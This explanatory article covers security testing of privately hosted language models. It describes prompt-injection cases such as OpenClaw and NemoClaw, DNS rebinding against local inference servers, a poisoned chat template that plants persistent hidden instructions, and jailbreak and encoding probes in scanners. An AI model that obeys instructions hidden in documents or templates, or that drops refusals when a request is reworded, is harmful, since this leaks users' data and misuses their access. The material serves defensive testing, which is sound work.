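# Security testing of privately hosted AI models

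## Private AI models and the kinds of test applied to them

A privately hosted AI model runs where an organisation intends only its own people and systems to reach it. It is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Staff and software send prompts to the model and receive its answers through a network address called an endpoint. Security testing means attacking the model and the software and machines around it, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses that an unauthorised attacker could use.

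"Private" describes where a model runs and has little to do with who made it. *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) sorts deployments by who built the model, where it runs and who manages the machines. By that scheme, a bank that runs Meta's Llama on its own hardware is in the same position as a bank that trained its own model. (Meta publishes Llama's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it.) A bank that sends its prompts over the internet to OpenAI is in a different position. Organizations usually host models privately to control sensitive data and to comply more easily with rules on where data may be stored. Private hosting sometimes also provides faster or cheaper answers.

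Private hosting takes several forms, and a tester meets different obstacles in each:

- On a laptop, a developer runs a small model through a program such as Ollama. The only user may be the person at the keyboard.
- On company servers, the organisation runs a larger model on its own graphics processors, and staff use it over the internal network.
- In a closed cloud network, the organisation rents machines from a provider such as Amazon but keeps the endpoint at an address that strangers on the internet cannot reach.
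- On a network with no outside connection, often called air-gapped, somebody has to carry in every update, and every testing tool, by hand.
- Inside an AI developer, a new model runs for a while before release, and only staff and invited testers can use it.

### Four layers that can fail

An imaginary insurer's IT department runs a help-desk assistant on company servers. An employee asks why her laptop will not connect to the office network. The application behind the chat window adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions hidden from her. It then searches the company's manuals and adds the best-matching passages to her question. All of this text goes to the inference server, the software that loads a model and answers requests to it (vLLM is a common one). The model writes a reply, which may include a request to open a repair ticket. The application carries out that request with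 a tool, a function it runs when the model requests it. All of this software runs on a machine with an operating system, disks and user accounts.

The model itself can fail even when the rest of the system works correctly. A user may get it to violate the system prompt, or it may recommend software that does not exist.

Failures in the application look more like ordinary security bugs. Suppose the document search also covers a folder of personnel files that the employee has no right to open, and returns passages from it. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange project of the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), counts this as a failure even if the model declines to use the passages, because the search has already given the model data that the employee isn't allowed to see. The guide therefore has testers query the search index directly, without the model,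 using different users' credentials. It takes the same approach to tools. If the rule "open tickets only for the person asking" exists only in the system prompt, nothing enforces it against an attacker who can manipulate the model, so the tester sends forged tool requests directly to the component that should refuse them.

Promptfoo, a maker of testing software, demonstrated an application-layer failure in OpenClaw, an assistant that can browse the web, read local files and send messages. It ran the assistant on a local machine, with message channels that looped back to that machine, and directed it to a malicious web page. Instructions on the page led the assistant to list its own capabilities, read local documents, write files and send unauthorised messages. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or message that the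 model later reads. Promptfoo concluded that the security boundary for such an assistant should be drawn around its actions rather than around the model. Promptfoo has a product to promote, and it tested only one set-up, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it would.

At the insurer, the inference server might accept requests from anyone in the building, not only from the help-desk application. A curious employee could then send prompts directly to the model and bypass the system prompt, the search permissions and any filter on the answers. Someone who gains an administrator's account can copy the weights and read the stored conversations without sending the model any prompts.

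Other guides divide systems differently. For AI agents, which take actions over several steps, the OWASP AI Exchange divides a penetration test into the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure and communication between agents. It divides document search alone into five layers, from file intake to the final answer. Recording the division matters more than the exact division used, because a test result applies only to the layers tested. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to name the layers they covered and to report untested layers as findings.

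### Scans, penetration tests and red-teaming

A scanner is a program that runs a prepared set of checks or attacks against a target and reports what succeeded. At the insurer, a conventional scanner would look for outdated software on the server, while a model scanner would send the assistant thousands of hostile prompts. The owner learns which of these attacks work against this configuration and roughly how often, but not whether other attacks would work.

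In a penetration test, people try to break into an agreed part of the system within a set time, combining what they find. A tester at the insurer might notice that the inference server requires no password, find an administrator's credentials in its logs and use them to take over the machine. A scanner could report the missing password without connecting it to the rest. A good penetration test produces a route that the owner can retrace step by step. If the testers find no route, their report shows only that these testers did not get in within the agreed time and scope.

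Red-teaming starts from a goal, such as learning a colleague's salary through the help-desk assistant. People or AI agents pursue the goal by any path the rules allow and adapt to what they find. Persistence alone can work against language models. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that restrictions that hold on the first turn of a conversation may fail by the tenth. One success proves that the goal can be reached, but a failed attempt is much harder to interpret, because a more skilled team, or the same team with another week, might have succeeded.

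Practitioners use the term "red-teaming" loosely. Computer security borrowed it from warfare, and Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, note that for language models it generally means drawing undesirable behaviour out of a model by interacting with it. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) contrasts "AI red teaming" with the traditional kind, which follows the stages of a network intrusion. The OWASP AI Exchange includes automated attack runs under AI red-teaming. A "red-team report" may therefore contain only the output of a scan, and its buyer should ask whether a person or a program adapted the attacks during the test.

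### The common tools

Three open-source tools dominate much of the discussion of model testing, and large AI companies own or lead all three.

| Tool | Owner | Licence | Version | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.18.0 (current on 5 December 2026) | Command-line scanner |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.2.1 (current on 4 December 2026) | Scanner, graphical interface and Python framework |
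| promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1 (released 25 October 2026) | Command-line tool and library for testing AI applications |

NVIDIA's garak scans large language models for vulnerabilities (NVIDIA, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*), and outside contributors help keep it up to date (NVIDIA, *garak*). Microsoft's AI red team developed PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), which supports automated scans, adaptive attacks and human-led testing (Microsoft, *PyRIT*). Lopez Munoz and colleagues (2024) designed it to work with any model or platform. It grew out of scripts the red team wrote in 2022, and Help Net Security's *PyRIT* cautions that it automates tedious work but does not replace manual red-teaming.

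OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March 2026, and Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the tool open source and to keep supporting other companies' models.

Red teaming tools are updated often, so a test result without a version number soon becomes hard to repeat. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) compared the tools on 9 November, when garak was at version 0.17.1 and PyRIT at 1.1.0. Both version numbers were out of date less than a month later.

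### Inside a model scanner

The design of garak is a good guide to model scanners in general. Derczynski and colleagues modelled it on Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses. Garak sends prompts instead of packets.

Garak calls its connection to the target a generator. The target can be anything that receives text and returns text, from a model file on the same laptop to a complete application at a web address. Reaching an endpoint inside a closed network takes extra arrangements. The choice of target determines which layers the scan covers. If the insurer's tester connects garak to the inference server, the scan tests the model alone. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends connecting to the application instead, with the same prompts, tools and permissions as in daily use, so that the test includes the application's filters.

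A probe is one attack prompt, or a family of them, aimed at a single kind of weakness. NVIDIA counts more than 190 probes in garak. Some try to make the model repeat its training data, and others use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Many probes work through a fixed list of prompts, but some adapt. One of these uses a second AI model to write each new message in response to the target's last reply, which makes garak somewhat closer to red-teaming.

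Buffs alter prompts before garak sends them. A buff may lowercase a prompt, paraphrase it, encode it, or translate it into another language and back. If a model refuses a request in plain English but complies with the same request when it is encoded, its refusal depended on how the request was written.

Detectors then examine the replies. Some search for telltale words, and others are small AI models trained to recognise features such as toxic language. By default, garak runs the probes one at a time and looks up the detectors for each. It writes every prompt, reply and verdict to a report file, copies the successful attacks into a separate "hit log" and produces a summary that opens in a web browser.

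The probe for invented software packages is a harmless example of the whole sequence, since the worst it can produce is a wrong name. Language models sometimes recommend code libraries that do not exist. An attacker who notices this can register the missing name on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, upload malicious code under that name and wait for someone to install it on a model's recommendation.

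Suppose the probe asks the help-desk assistant for Python code that reads the text in scanned claim forms. The generator submits the prompt five times, garak's default, because a language model's answers vary between attempts. Four answers use real libraries, and the fifth uses a library with a plausible name that nobody has ever published. The detector looks up each library name on PyPI, fails to find one and records a hit. On the screen, garak prints 4/5, meaning that four of the five answers were acceptable, and marks the row FAIL. One hit is enough for a FAIL, so a row with one hit in 840 answers gets the same label as a row with 840 hits.

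The reliability of the result depends on the detector's rule. A simple look-up would pass an invented package name once an attacker had registered it, which is when the name becomes dangerous. In private settings, the detector may also flag correct recommendations. If the insurer's programmers keep a library in an internal repository, the assistant may recommend it correctly and still be flagged because PyPI has no record of it. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of automatic detection and suggest that precise measurement may require people to label sample answers for each model. They also place insufficient access controls and code execution outside garak's scope, so a clean scan of the insurer's assistant would still miss the open inference server.

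### Attack success rate

Model scanners and research papers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge can be a rule or an AI model; in garak, it is the detector. If the judge counts one answer in five as a successful attack, the rate is 20%.

That figure can mislead, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and can keep trying. garak's *Reporting* therefore adds a measure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts with the same prompt succeeds. It borrows the formula from a 2021 method for grading AI-written code. If a prompt produced *n* answers, of which *c* were hits, then

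$$\text{hit@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* answers, drawn at random from the *n*, are all harmless. With one hit in five answers, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages the result over all prompts.

If five prompts get five answers each and five of the 25 answers are hits, the attack success rate is 20% however the hits are distributed. Hit@5 does depend on the distribution. It is 100% if each prompt succeeded once, and a persistent attacker could then expect to get through with any of them. It is 20% if one prompt succeeded every time and the others never did, in which case the owner has one specific weakness to fix.

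When garak has at least 30 results, it also prints a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in a limited sample. Unless it has data on the detector's error rate, it calculates the interval as if the detector made no mistakes, so the interval can be narrow even when the figure it surrounds is wrong.

Derczynski and colleagues thought it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, since users choose different probes and settings. The current version nevertheless grades a target from 1 to 5 against other recently tested models and systems, as well as on an absolute scale. A model can get a good relative grade because the others did poorly.

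The meaning of a failure rate depends on the model's policy and the harm a failure could cause. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model has no failures until somebody decides what it may not do. The OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing rare outcomes with a high impact. If the help-desk assistant invents a library in 2% of its answers, the insurer has a nuisance to manage, but if it discloses an administrator's password at the same rate, an attacker can get the password in an afternoon.

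## Why a model that is off the internet still needs testing

An organisation can give two respectable reasons for leaving a private model untested. One is isolation:

1. Outsiders have no network route to the model's endpoint.
2. Nobody can attack a model without such a route.
3. Outsiders therefore cannot attack this model, and the organisation already trusts its own staff.

The other is the supplier's own testing:

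1. The supplier tested the model before releasing it.
2. The copy that the organisation runs behaves like the copy that the supplier tested.
3. The supplier looked for the failures that would hurt this organisation.
4. Further tests would therefore only repeat old ones.

Outsiders can sometimes reach a privately hosted model. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but security researchers at SentinelLABS and Censys found more than 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in early 2026, according to the security site ClawVitals. Outsiders have also broken into Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant.

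Even if a model is off the internet, an attacker does not need a direct connection to it. They can reach it through an employee's web browser or any document the model reads.

### How a web page reaches a local model

Suppose one of the insurer's programmers runs a small model on her laptop. The inference server listens at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so no other machine can connect to it. Her browser can connect because it runs on the same laptop, and it also runs scripts from the websites she visits.

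Browsers limit those scripts through the same-origin policy. A script may freely read replies only from the origin of its own page, and an origin consists of a protocol, a host name and a port number. A script from a stranger's website therefore cannot normally read what the laptop's inference server returns. But the policy compares names, whereas connections go to numerical addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses, and the owner of a domain controls the translation. An attack called DNS rebinding exploits this:

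1. The programmer opens a page on the attacker's domain. Her browser looks up the name, and the attacker's DNS server returns the address of the attacker's web server, with an expiry time of a few seconds.
2. The browser loads the page and runs its script.
3. After the address expires, the script sends a new request to the same name, and the browser looks the name up again.
4. This time the attacker's DNS server returns 127.0.0.1.
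5. The request goes to the inference server on the laptop. The protocol, name and port have not changed, so the browser lets the script read the reply and pass it on to the attacker.

The company's firewall detects only an employee visiting a website. The browser sends the attacker's prompts to the model on the same laptop, so those requests never cross the network.

The technique dates from 1996 and is easy to block. Every web request carries a Host header containing the name the browser looked up. In step 5 that name is the attacker's domain, so a server that accepts only local names refuses the request. Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, showed that Ollama lacked this check and that a malicious page could use it to copy files from the user's computer. Ollama's developers wrote a fix on the day they received the report and released it six days later.

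### Fourteen tools, eight of them exploitable

Other developers had not done the same. *Private by Design or Exposed by Default?* (Duma, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, examined 14 popular tools for running models locally. Duma first sent each server a request with a foreign name in the Host header to see whether it would answer. Duma then ran live attacks on Linux and Windows 11, using Firefox 137 and Chrome 135 without ad-blockers or similar extensions. Nearly all the tools ran with their default settings, although three needed their server switched on first.

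Eight tools were exploitable. All eight let a malicious web page list the installed models and run prompts on them, and some allowed considerably more.

| Tool | What else a malicious page could do | Fixed by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4All | Obtain the contents of uploaded documents | No |
| Jan AI | Read past conversations | Yes |
| Llama.cpp | Read conversations and write files, but only with non-default settings | No |
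| Llamafile | Nothing further | No |
| LM Studio | Nothing further | No |
| LocalAI | Install, load and delete models | No |
| Text Generation WebUI | Read and alter conversations, install models, change settings | Yes |
| vLLM | Nothing further | No, but its maintainers were working on a fix |

The rebinding attacks succeeded 7 to 15 seconds after the page opened. Attacks on Llama.cpp, Llamafile and vLLM did not need rebinding. Their servers marked each reply as readable by any website, so an ordinary script could contact them directly, and the attack took a second or two.

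Of the six remaining tools, two showed the attacker their interface but gave no access to the victim's data. The other four resisted the attack because Open WebUI required a login, AnythingLLM required a key, Chatbox ran no server, and Msty passed its requests to an Ollama server that already had the 2024 fix. Duma recommends the same measures for other tools: checking the Host header, requiring keys or logins, and letting only a short list of websites read replies. Users can also set their browser to refuse unencrypted connections, which defeats rebinding.

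One student did this work, but the results are easy to verify, and the makers of Jan AI and Text Generation WebUI changed their software because of them. The figure of eight in 14 describes popular products in spring 2025 and does not measure how many organisations are vulnerable now.

Duma tested only personal machines. A company server is open to a similar attack, because the attacker's DNS server can return an internal address instead of 127.0.0.1, and an employee's browser will connect to it. The attack works only if the attacker knows or guesses the address and the server accepts unencrypted requests without a password.

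Browsers have become stricter since Duma's tests. Chrome 142 introduced a permission prompt that appears before a public website can send requests to the local network (Chromestatus, *Intent to Extend Experiment*). In *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis from the same university, van Ieperen (2026) concluded that the prompt stops classic rebinding. The thesis also mentions a newer variant, discovered as the thesis neared completion, that gets around the prompt by opening a new window. Van Ieperen had not tested it and thought a user would be more likely to notice it.

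The more ordinary danger is that people click "allow" out of habit. Van Ieperen surveyed 45,000 websites and found many that contact the local network for routine reasons, such as detecting bots, and each can trigger a prompt. Firefox's position is less clear. The Linux news site LWN (2026) reported in April that Firefox 150 had turned on similar restrictions for all users, then added that Mozilla seemed to have removed any mention of them from its announcement.

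### The NemoClaw flaw

A change of settings can remove the protection a server gets from checking the Host header. This happened in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's open-source package for running agents such as OpenClaw inside a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and programs an agent can reach. NemoClaw can run the agent's model on the same computer through Ollama.

Itach and Luz (2026) found the flaw, now CVE-2026-65105, for the company Oasis Security and described it in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*. The sandbox runs in a container that cannot reach the host computer's 127.0.0.1, so NemoClaw started Ollama at 0.0.0.0, which makes a server listen on every network connection the computer has. Ollama skips its Host check whenever it listens beyond its own machine, so NemoClaw had in effect switched off the 2024 fix. Ollama's remaining check compares the website that sent a request with the name in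 the Host header. After rebinding, both are the attacker's domain, so the request passes, and Ollama had no password to stop it. The installer also displayed a message that Ollama was on "localhost", which could easily reassure a user who knew what to look for.

With this access, the researchers could have deleted the model or run prompts on it, but they instead edited its chat template, a change that was much harder to notice. The template is stored with the model, and the inference server uses it to convert the list of messages in a conversation into a single text for the model to read. The researchers' web page fetched the template, inserted an instruction into the part that formats system prompts, and saved the result.

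The attacker put the instruction in the template, which applies after OpenClaw sends its system prompt, so the model received that prompt with the instruction appended. Changing the stored system prompt would have had no effect, because OpenClaw overrides it with its own. The instruction persisted in every new conversation and affected every program that used the model, while the model's name and size stayed the same. In the demonstration, the agent answered a prompt normally before the visit to the web page and answered the same prompt with a planted marker afterwards.

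The sandbox offers little help here. As Itach and Luz point out, an agent usually has permission to use code repositories, internal services and messaging systems, and a hidden instruction can make it misuse all of them without leaving the sandbox. A model scan may not find the change either. If the instruction applies only to code reviews, for example, probes about other subjects will not trigger it. Comparing the template with a saved copy would reveal the change, and eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) advises administrators to keep such copies.

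NVIDIA rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 and warns that it could leak information and cause denial of service. The official scoring, reproduced in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), lists no effect on integrity (protection against unauthorised changes). That is hard to reconcile with a demonstration in which a web page rewrote part of the model's configuration. An organisation that prioritises patches by these scores could underestimate this flaw.

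The patch history differs by platform:

- **macOS and Linux.** Luz told The Hacker News, for *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), that version 0.0.35 fixed the problem. NVIDIA's bulletin covers Linux only and lists version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed. eSecurity Planet therefore recommends checking that the installed code contains the specific correction, f06796ff3, and not relying on the version number.
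- **Windows.** On 25 August 2026 there was only a warning, according to Luz. NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* still had the Windows installation listening at 0.0.0.0 in version 0.0.35. By late November, NVIDIA's *Set Up Ollama* described a different arrangement, in which Ollama stays at 127.0.0.1 and NemoClaw refuses to use a Windows server that accepts a request with an untrusted Host header.

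That last step is almost the same check that Duma ran on the 14 tools. Any administrator can do it with one command, without sending the model a prompt.

### Insiders, infected laptops and documents

Any device on the same part of the network could use NemoClaw's Ollama server directly, so an insider would not need rebinding. If the insurer had such a server, a contractor with a laptop on the office network could rewrite the chat template, and colleagues would receive altered answers with no sign of a break-in. If the server were also unpatched, the contractor might be able to read other people's conversations from Ollama's memory through a flaw that *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes.

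An attacker who has taken over a laptop can use the AI model on it. Lucas (2026) demonstrated this in *Living off the Local Model* with Gemini Nano, a small model that Google includes in Chrome. Using only software that comes with the operating system, Lucas had the model read a password from a webcam image, open an encrypted archive, sort through the contents and prepare a private key for theft. The user did nothing during the simulated attack. The model runs entirely on the laptop, so network monitoring does not capture the prompts. The insurer may have hundreds of such models without having decided to host any, and a list of private models that omits them is incomplete.

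Indirect prompt injection works even when no attacker has access to the network. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24222* describes an earlier flaw in NemoClaw versions before 0.0.18. Text from an attacker could cause the agent to read and send out the host computer's environment variables, which are settings where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. At the insurer, the text could arrive in a repair invoice that a customer attaches to a claim. An employee asks the agent to summarise the invoice, and the agent follows the instructions hidden in it. The attacker never connects to the endpoint, so the second premise of the isolation argument fails however good the firewall is.

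### What changes after the supplier's tests

Suppliers test their models, some extensively, but the copy in use may not behave like the copy they tested.

Suppose the insurer downloads an open-weight model, whose 8 billion weights are available to anyone. It fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 20,000 old letters to customers. It then compresses the result by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory the weights need from 16 gigabytes to 4. Finally, it writes a system prompt and connects the model to the help desk.

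Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that produce the model's refusals. The letters contain answers and hardly any refusals, so the training pushes the model towards answering, even though nobody at the insurer intended to make it less safe. Compression rounds every weight, and the model can remain fluent afterwards but answer a request it had narrowly refused before. Heavy compression can also make some attacks fail, because the model may become unable to follow an attacker's more elaborate instructions.

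A new system prompt can introduce new weaknesses. "Always give the employee a complete answer" is a sensible rule for a help desk, but an attacker can cite it as a reason for the model to reveal information it should withhold.

The size of these effects depends on the model, the training data and the compression method, so the insurer needs to measure them itself. It can run the same probes, with the same settings, on the downloaded model and the finished one. If the scanner collects 1,000 answers from each, and the judge counts 20 successful attacks on the downloaded model and 90 on the finished one, the attack success rate has risen from 2% to 9%. Another run between fine-tuning and compression would show which step raised the rate more.

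The insurer's downloaded weights do not include the safeguards that a supplier can build around an online service. The supplier can have separate programs inspect prompts and answers, and it can close the accounts of people who misuse the service. If the supplier tested its online service with those programs running, the results do not apply to the model on the insurer's server.

In a test by Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for AI developers and other clients, models differed widely in how often they gave answers usable in a cyberattack. In September 2026, Scale's staff sent each of six models 1,849 prompts written by people, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it served an attack and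 was specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer doesn't release, stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

Scale sells this kind of testing, and its figures need careful reading. The 44% is the result for a single model, not an average for open-weight models. Each attack consisted of one message, so the test did not measure what a persistent attacker could achieve. Scale also did not compare one model before and after fine-tuning, so the gap cannot be attributed to changes that users make. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that an organisation may lose most of the refusals it relies on when it replaces a closed model with an open-weight one, and it should test for this before switching.

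The supplier also cannot know which failures would hurt this organisation. No general test covers the insurer's personnel folder or its rule about repair tickets.

### The sceptic's case, and what can wait

Even if all this is true, there are good reasons to doubt that a staff-only assistant needs the same testing as a public chatbot.

Most of these attacks need a foothold. Rebinding works only if an employee opens a malicious page in a browser that lets the request through, while a server without a password is running at an address the attacker has guessed. Lucas assumed that the attacker already controlled the laptop, and such an attacker may find the employee's email more valuable than the model. Reports of real attacks also suggest that private servers are at less risk than exposed ones. The Hacker News said in August that it knew of no exploitation of the NemoClaw flaw, whereas ClawVitals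 reports that attackers are hijacking Ollama servers open to the internet.

The users are also known. The insurer's staff log in under their own names, work under contract and can lose their jobs, so a curious colleague has much more reason to hold back than an anonymous stranger would. Logging helps less against outsiders who act through an employee. If a malicious page sends prompts from the programmer's browser, or a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the agent open a file, the action may well be logged under the employee's name.

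The sceptic is most clearly right about content probes. If a claims handler coaxes the assistant into writing an insult, only the claims handler sees it. An employee who wants help with a cyberattack can download the same open-weight model at home. Refusals can also block legitimate work. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and the insurer's own security team may need help with a port scan, a search for open connections on a network.

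The insurer can therefore run broad scans for offensive language and general dangerous knowledge when it changes the model, instead of every week. The same goes for tests for jailbreaks that produce only text the user could find elsewhere. This stops being reasonable once the assistant's answers go to customers or the assistant can act on what it writes.

Most of the checks that should not wait are quick. They show which addresses the server listens on, whether it requires a password, whether it rejects a foreign Host header, and whether the chat template matches the saved copy. Testing document search and tools for indirect prompt injection takes longer, but it should not wait either if the model reads material from outside.

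On an air-gapped network, an outside website can't carry out a DNS rebinding attack because no browser there can load the attacker's page, and stolen data has no network route out. But people still bring in documents, and an instruction hidden in one of them can alter the model's answer or trigger a tool, just as it could on any other network.

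## Connecting a scanner to a model inside a private network

A firewall that blocks outsiders from a private model also blocks a scanner that runs on a supplier's computers. The owner can run the scanner inside the network, give it a way through the firewall, or make the model reachable at an address outside the network.

Suppose the insurer's model runs on a vLLM server at the address 10.20.0.15. The server is on a private subnet, a part of the company network whose addresses cannot be reached from the internet. The firewall lets machines inside the network open connections to the outside but drops any connection attempted from outside. The server answers only requests that include its key, a long secret string.

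An insurer fine-tuned a model on its old letters. In one test, the scanner prompts the model to complete a letter beginning "Dear Mrs Novak, regarding your claim". A successful attack could produce a real customer's details, and how the scanner connects to the model determines who else receives them.

### A scanner inside the network

Qualys sells a vulnerability scanner that customers install on their own network as a physical or virtual appliance. Its AI testing product, TotalAI, can send prompts from that appliance. Modasiya, in *Guard Against GenAI and LLM Risks from Development to Deployment*, presents this as a way to test internal models without exposing them. Qualys's *Get Started with TotalAI* states that the customer must also install Qualys's engine for scanning web applications.

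An administrator first registers the model on Qualys's cloud platform. According to Qualys' *New Model Onboarding*, this means entering the endpoint's address, the model's ID and, if the server requires one, its key. The administrator then chooses an external or an internal scanner. With an internal one, the test runs as follows:

1. The administrator launches the scan on the platform, and the appliance picks up the job.
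2. The appliance sends the Novak prompt and the key to 10.20.0.15 over the company network.
3. vLLM checks the key and returns the model's letter to the appliance.
4. The appliance reports what it found, and the insurer reads the findings on the platform.

The prompt and the answer stay inside the firewall during steps 2 and 3, but the key is already outside it because the administrator typed it into Qualys's platform. The findings also leave the network, and a finding that proves a leak may quote the leaked text. The insurer should ask Qualys how much of each answer a finding contains.

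This route needs no incoming connection, but it adds a machine that can reach private addresses and takes its jobs from outside the network. Qualys' *Internal Scanner Appliance* warns that if a program updates a scheduled scan without naming an appliance, Qualys uses an external scanner by default. An external scanner has no route to 10.20.0.15, so the insurer should check after any such update that the scan still reaches the model.

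Trend Micro's scanner is a command-line program that runs on a laptop or server. Trend Micro requires only that it can reach the model over HTTP, the standard web protocol. The model's key stays on that machine, in an environment variable. By default, though, the program sends every answer to a judge that Trend Micro hosts, and it also uploads the results. The Novak letter would therefore leave the network even though the scanner is inside it. The program replaces the personal data it detects with labels before it stores or uploads results. Trend Micro describes this as a step applied to results, so the insurer should not count on it to remove personal data from the answers sent to the judge.

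The self-hosted option runs the scan service, including the judge, in the customer's own Amazon cloud account. Trend Micro then receives only the results, which exclude transcripts by default, and the customer can turn off that upload too. Trend Micro advertises self-hosting for "on-premises or private cloud" environments, but its detailed instructions cover only Amazon's cloud. If the insurer runs its vLLM server in its own basement, the letter still goes to an Amazon data centre, though to an account the insurer controls. A simpler alternative is to choose another model as the judge, which could run on the same subnet.

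### A relay to an outside scanner

A relay lets an outside scanner use a connection that a machine inside the network has opened. On an ordinary web connection, a browser sends a request and the server replies. A WebSocket begins the same way but stays open, so either end can send messages at any time. Because the relay opens the connection from inside, the firewall allows it and the attack prompts that the scanner sends back over it.

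The designs in Palo Alto Networks' *Network Channels* and Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Through the Relay Bridge* are nearly the same. Palo Alto's relay is a "client" that serves a "channel", and Enkrypt's is a "bridge". In both, the prompt takes this path:

1. The relay opens a WebSocket to the supplier's server and identifies itself with a secret. Enkrypt uses port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
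2. The supplier's scanner hands the Novak prompt to that server, which sends it down the WebSocket.
3. The relay puts the prompt into an ordinary web request and sends it to 10.20.0.15.
4. vLLM returns the letter to the relay.
5. The relay sends the letter up the WebSocket to the supplier.

Nothing outside the network opens a connection to the model, but every answer leaves the network. Palo Alto says the prompts start in its services and the answers return there, yet Prisma AIRS CLI's *End-to-End Walkthrough*, a guide to a command-line tool for Palo Alto's service, claims that this route "keeps the scan traffic inside your cluster". Enkrypt lets customers download the individual prompts and replies afterwards, so it must be storing them.

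#### Where the secrets sit

A relay needs one secret to identify itself to the supplier and another, the model's key, to get an answer from vLLM. The supplier usually holds the model's key. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure Authentication for a Target* describes how the company stores it in Google Secret Manager, a cloud service for passwords and keys, and inserts it into each request. The insurer can avoid sharing the key by writing a custom adapter, a short Python script that calls the model. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Custom Target Adapters*, the script and its credentials stay on the customer's infrastructure. The adapter runs beside the relay and needs version 1.4.0 or later of Palo Alto's client.

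In Enkrypt AI's example, the model's key leaves the private network, though the instructions are easy to misread on this point. According to the instructions, the bridge, not Enkrypt, authenticates to the model, and customers should never put the model's key in the usual field. The bridge takes the key from a field called `target_headers`, but the customer sends that field to Enkrypt's servers in the request that starts the scan. The key then comes back through the firewall with the prompts. To keep the key inside the network, the insurer could leave out `target_headers` and run a small program next to the bridge that adds the key to each request.

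The relay's own secret needs as much care. Enkrypt identifies customers by their API key alone, so a thief who has the key can start scans and read the results. The web address of Enkrypt's live log contains this key, so an employee who pastes the address into a support ticket exposes the key. Palo Alto's client uses an ID and a secret that belong to a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. Palo Alto Networks' *Networks Channels Management* instructs customers to give that account the Superuser role. Forwarding prompts should not require such a broad role, and anyone who copies the secret from the relay's machine gets the role's permissions. The insurer should ask whether a narrower role works.

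#### What the relay can reach

Once a relay is running, someone outside the network can choose requests that a machine inside will send. With Enkrypt, the request that starts a scan specifies the internal address to test, so someone who stole the insurer's Enkrypt key could specify a different address. The bridge sends only chat requests, which limits the damage, but another department's model would answer them if it didn't require a password.

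The remedy is to set a list of allowed hosts on the bridge, so that it can call only those machines. A thief who has only the Enkrypt key cannot change the list from outside. Enkrypt AI introduces the list in its advice on serving several models, but an organisation with a single model needs it just as much. The list doesn't limit ports, so the insurer should add a firewall rule that lets the bridge reach only vLLM's port on 10.20.0.15.

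The same kind of rule works for Palo Alto's client, since one channel can serve every target the client can reach. The client needs outbound access to three Palo Alto addresses, one for the service, one for logging in and one for downloading software. The insurer can block all other outbound connections from the client.

#### Certificates

The vLLM server uses a certificate, a signed digital document, to prove its identity to the relay. Many companies sign certificates for internal machines through a private certificate authority. By default, Enkrypt's bridge trusts only public authorities, so it would reject the insurer's server.

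An administrator can turn the check off with one setting, and the scan will run. But any machine that takes over the address 10.20.0.15 can then pose as the model, collect the key and give the scanner harmless answers. Enkrypt tells customers not to use the setting and explains how to add the private authority to those the bridge trusts instead.

Palo Alto's advice is less careful. For customers who run the client on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, its instructions for custom certificates are to switch verification off, with a warning to make sure the endpoint can be trusted. Yet Palo Alto Networks' *Network Channels Client Versions* lists support for a customer's own certificate authority from version 1.2.3, mainly for companies whose firewalls inspect encrypted traffic. The insurer should try this before switching verification off, and should use version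 1.3.3 or later because version 1.3.2 could hang at startup with such a certificate.

#### When the link drops

Scans last long enough that the connection can fail before they finish. In the Prisma AIRS CLI walkthrough, a scan of 574 prompts against a model on a single vLLM server took about 20 minutes, and a full scan can be many times larger.

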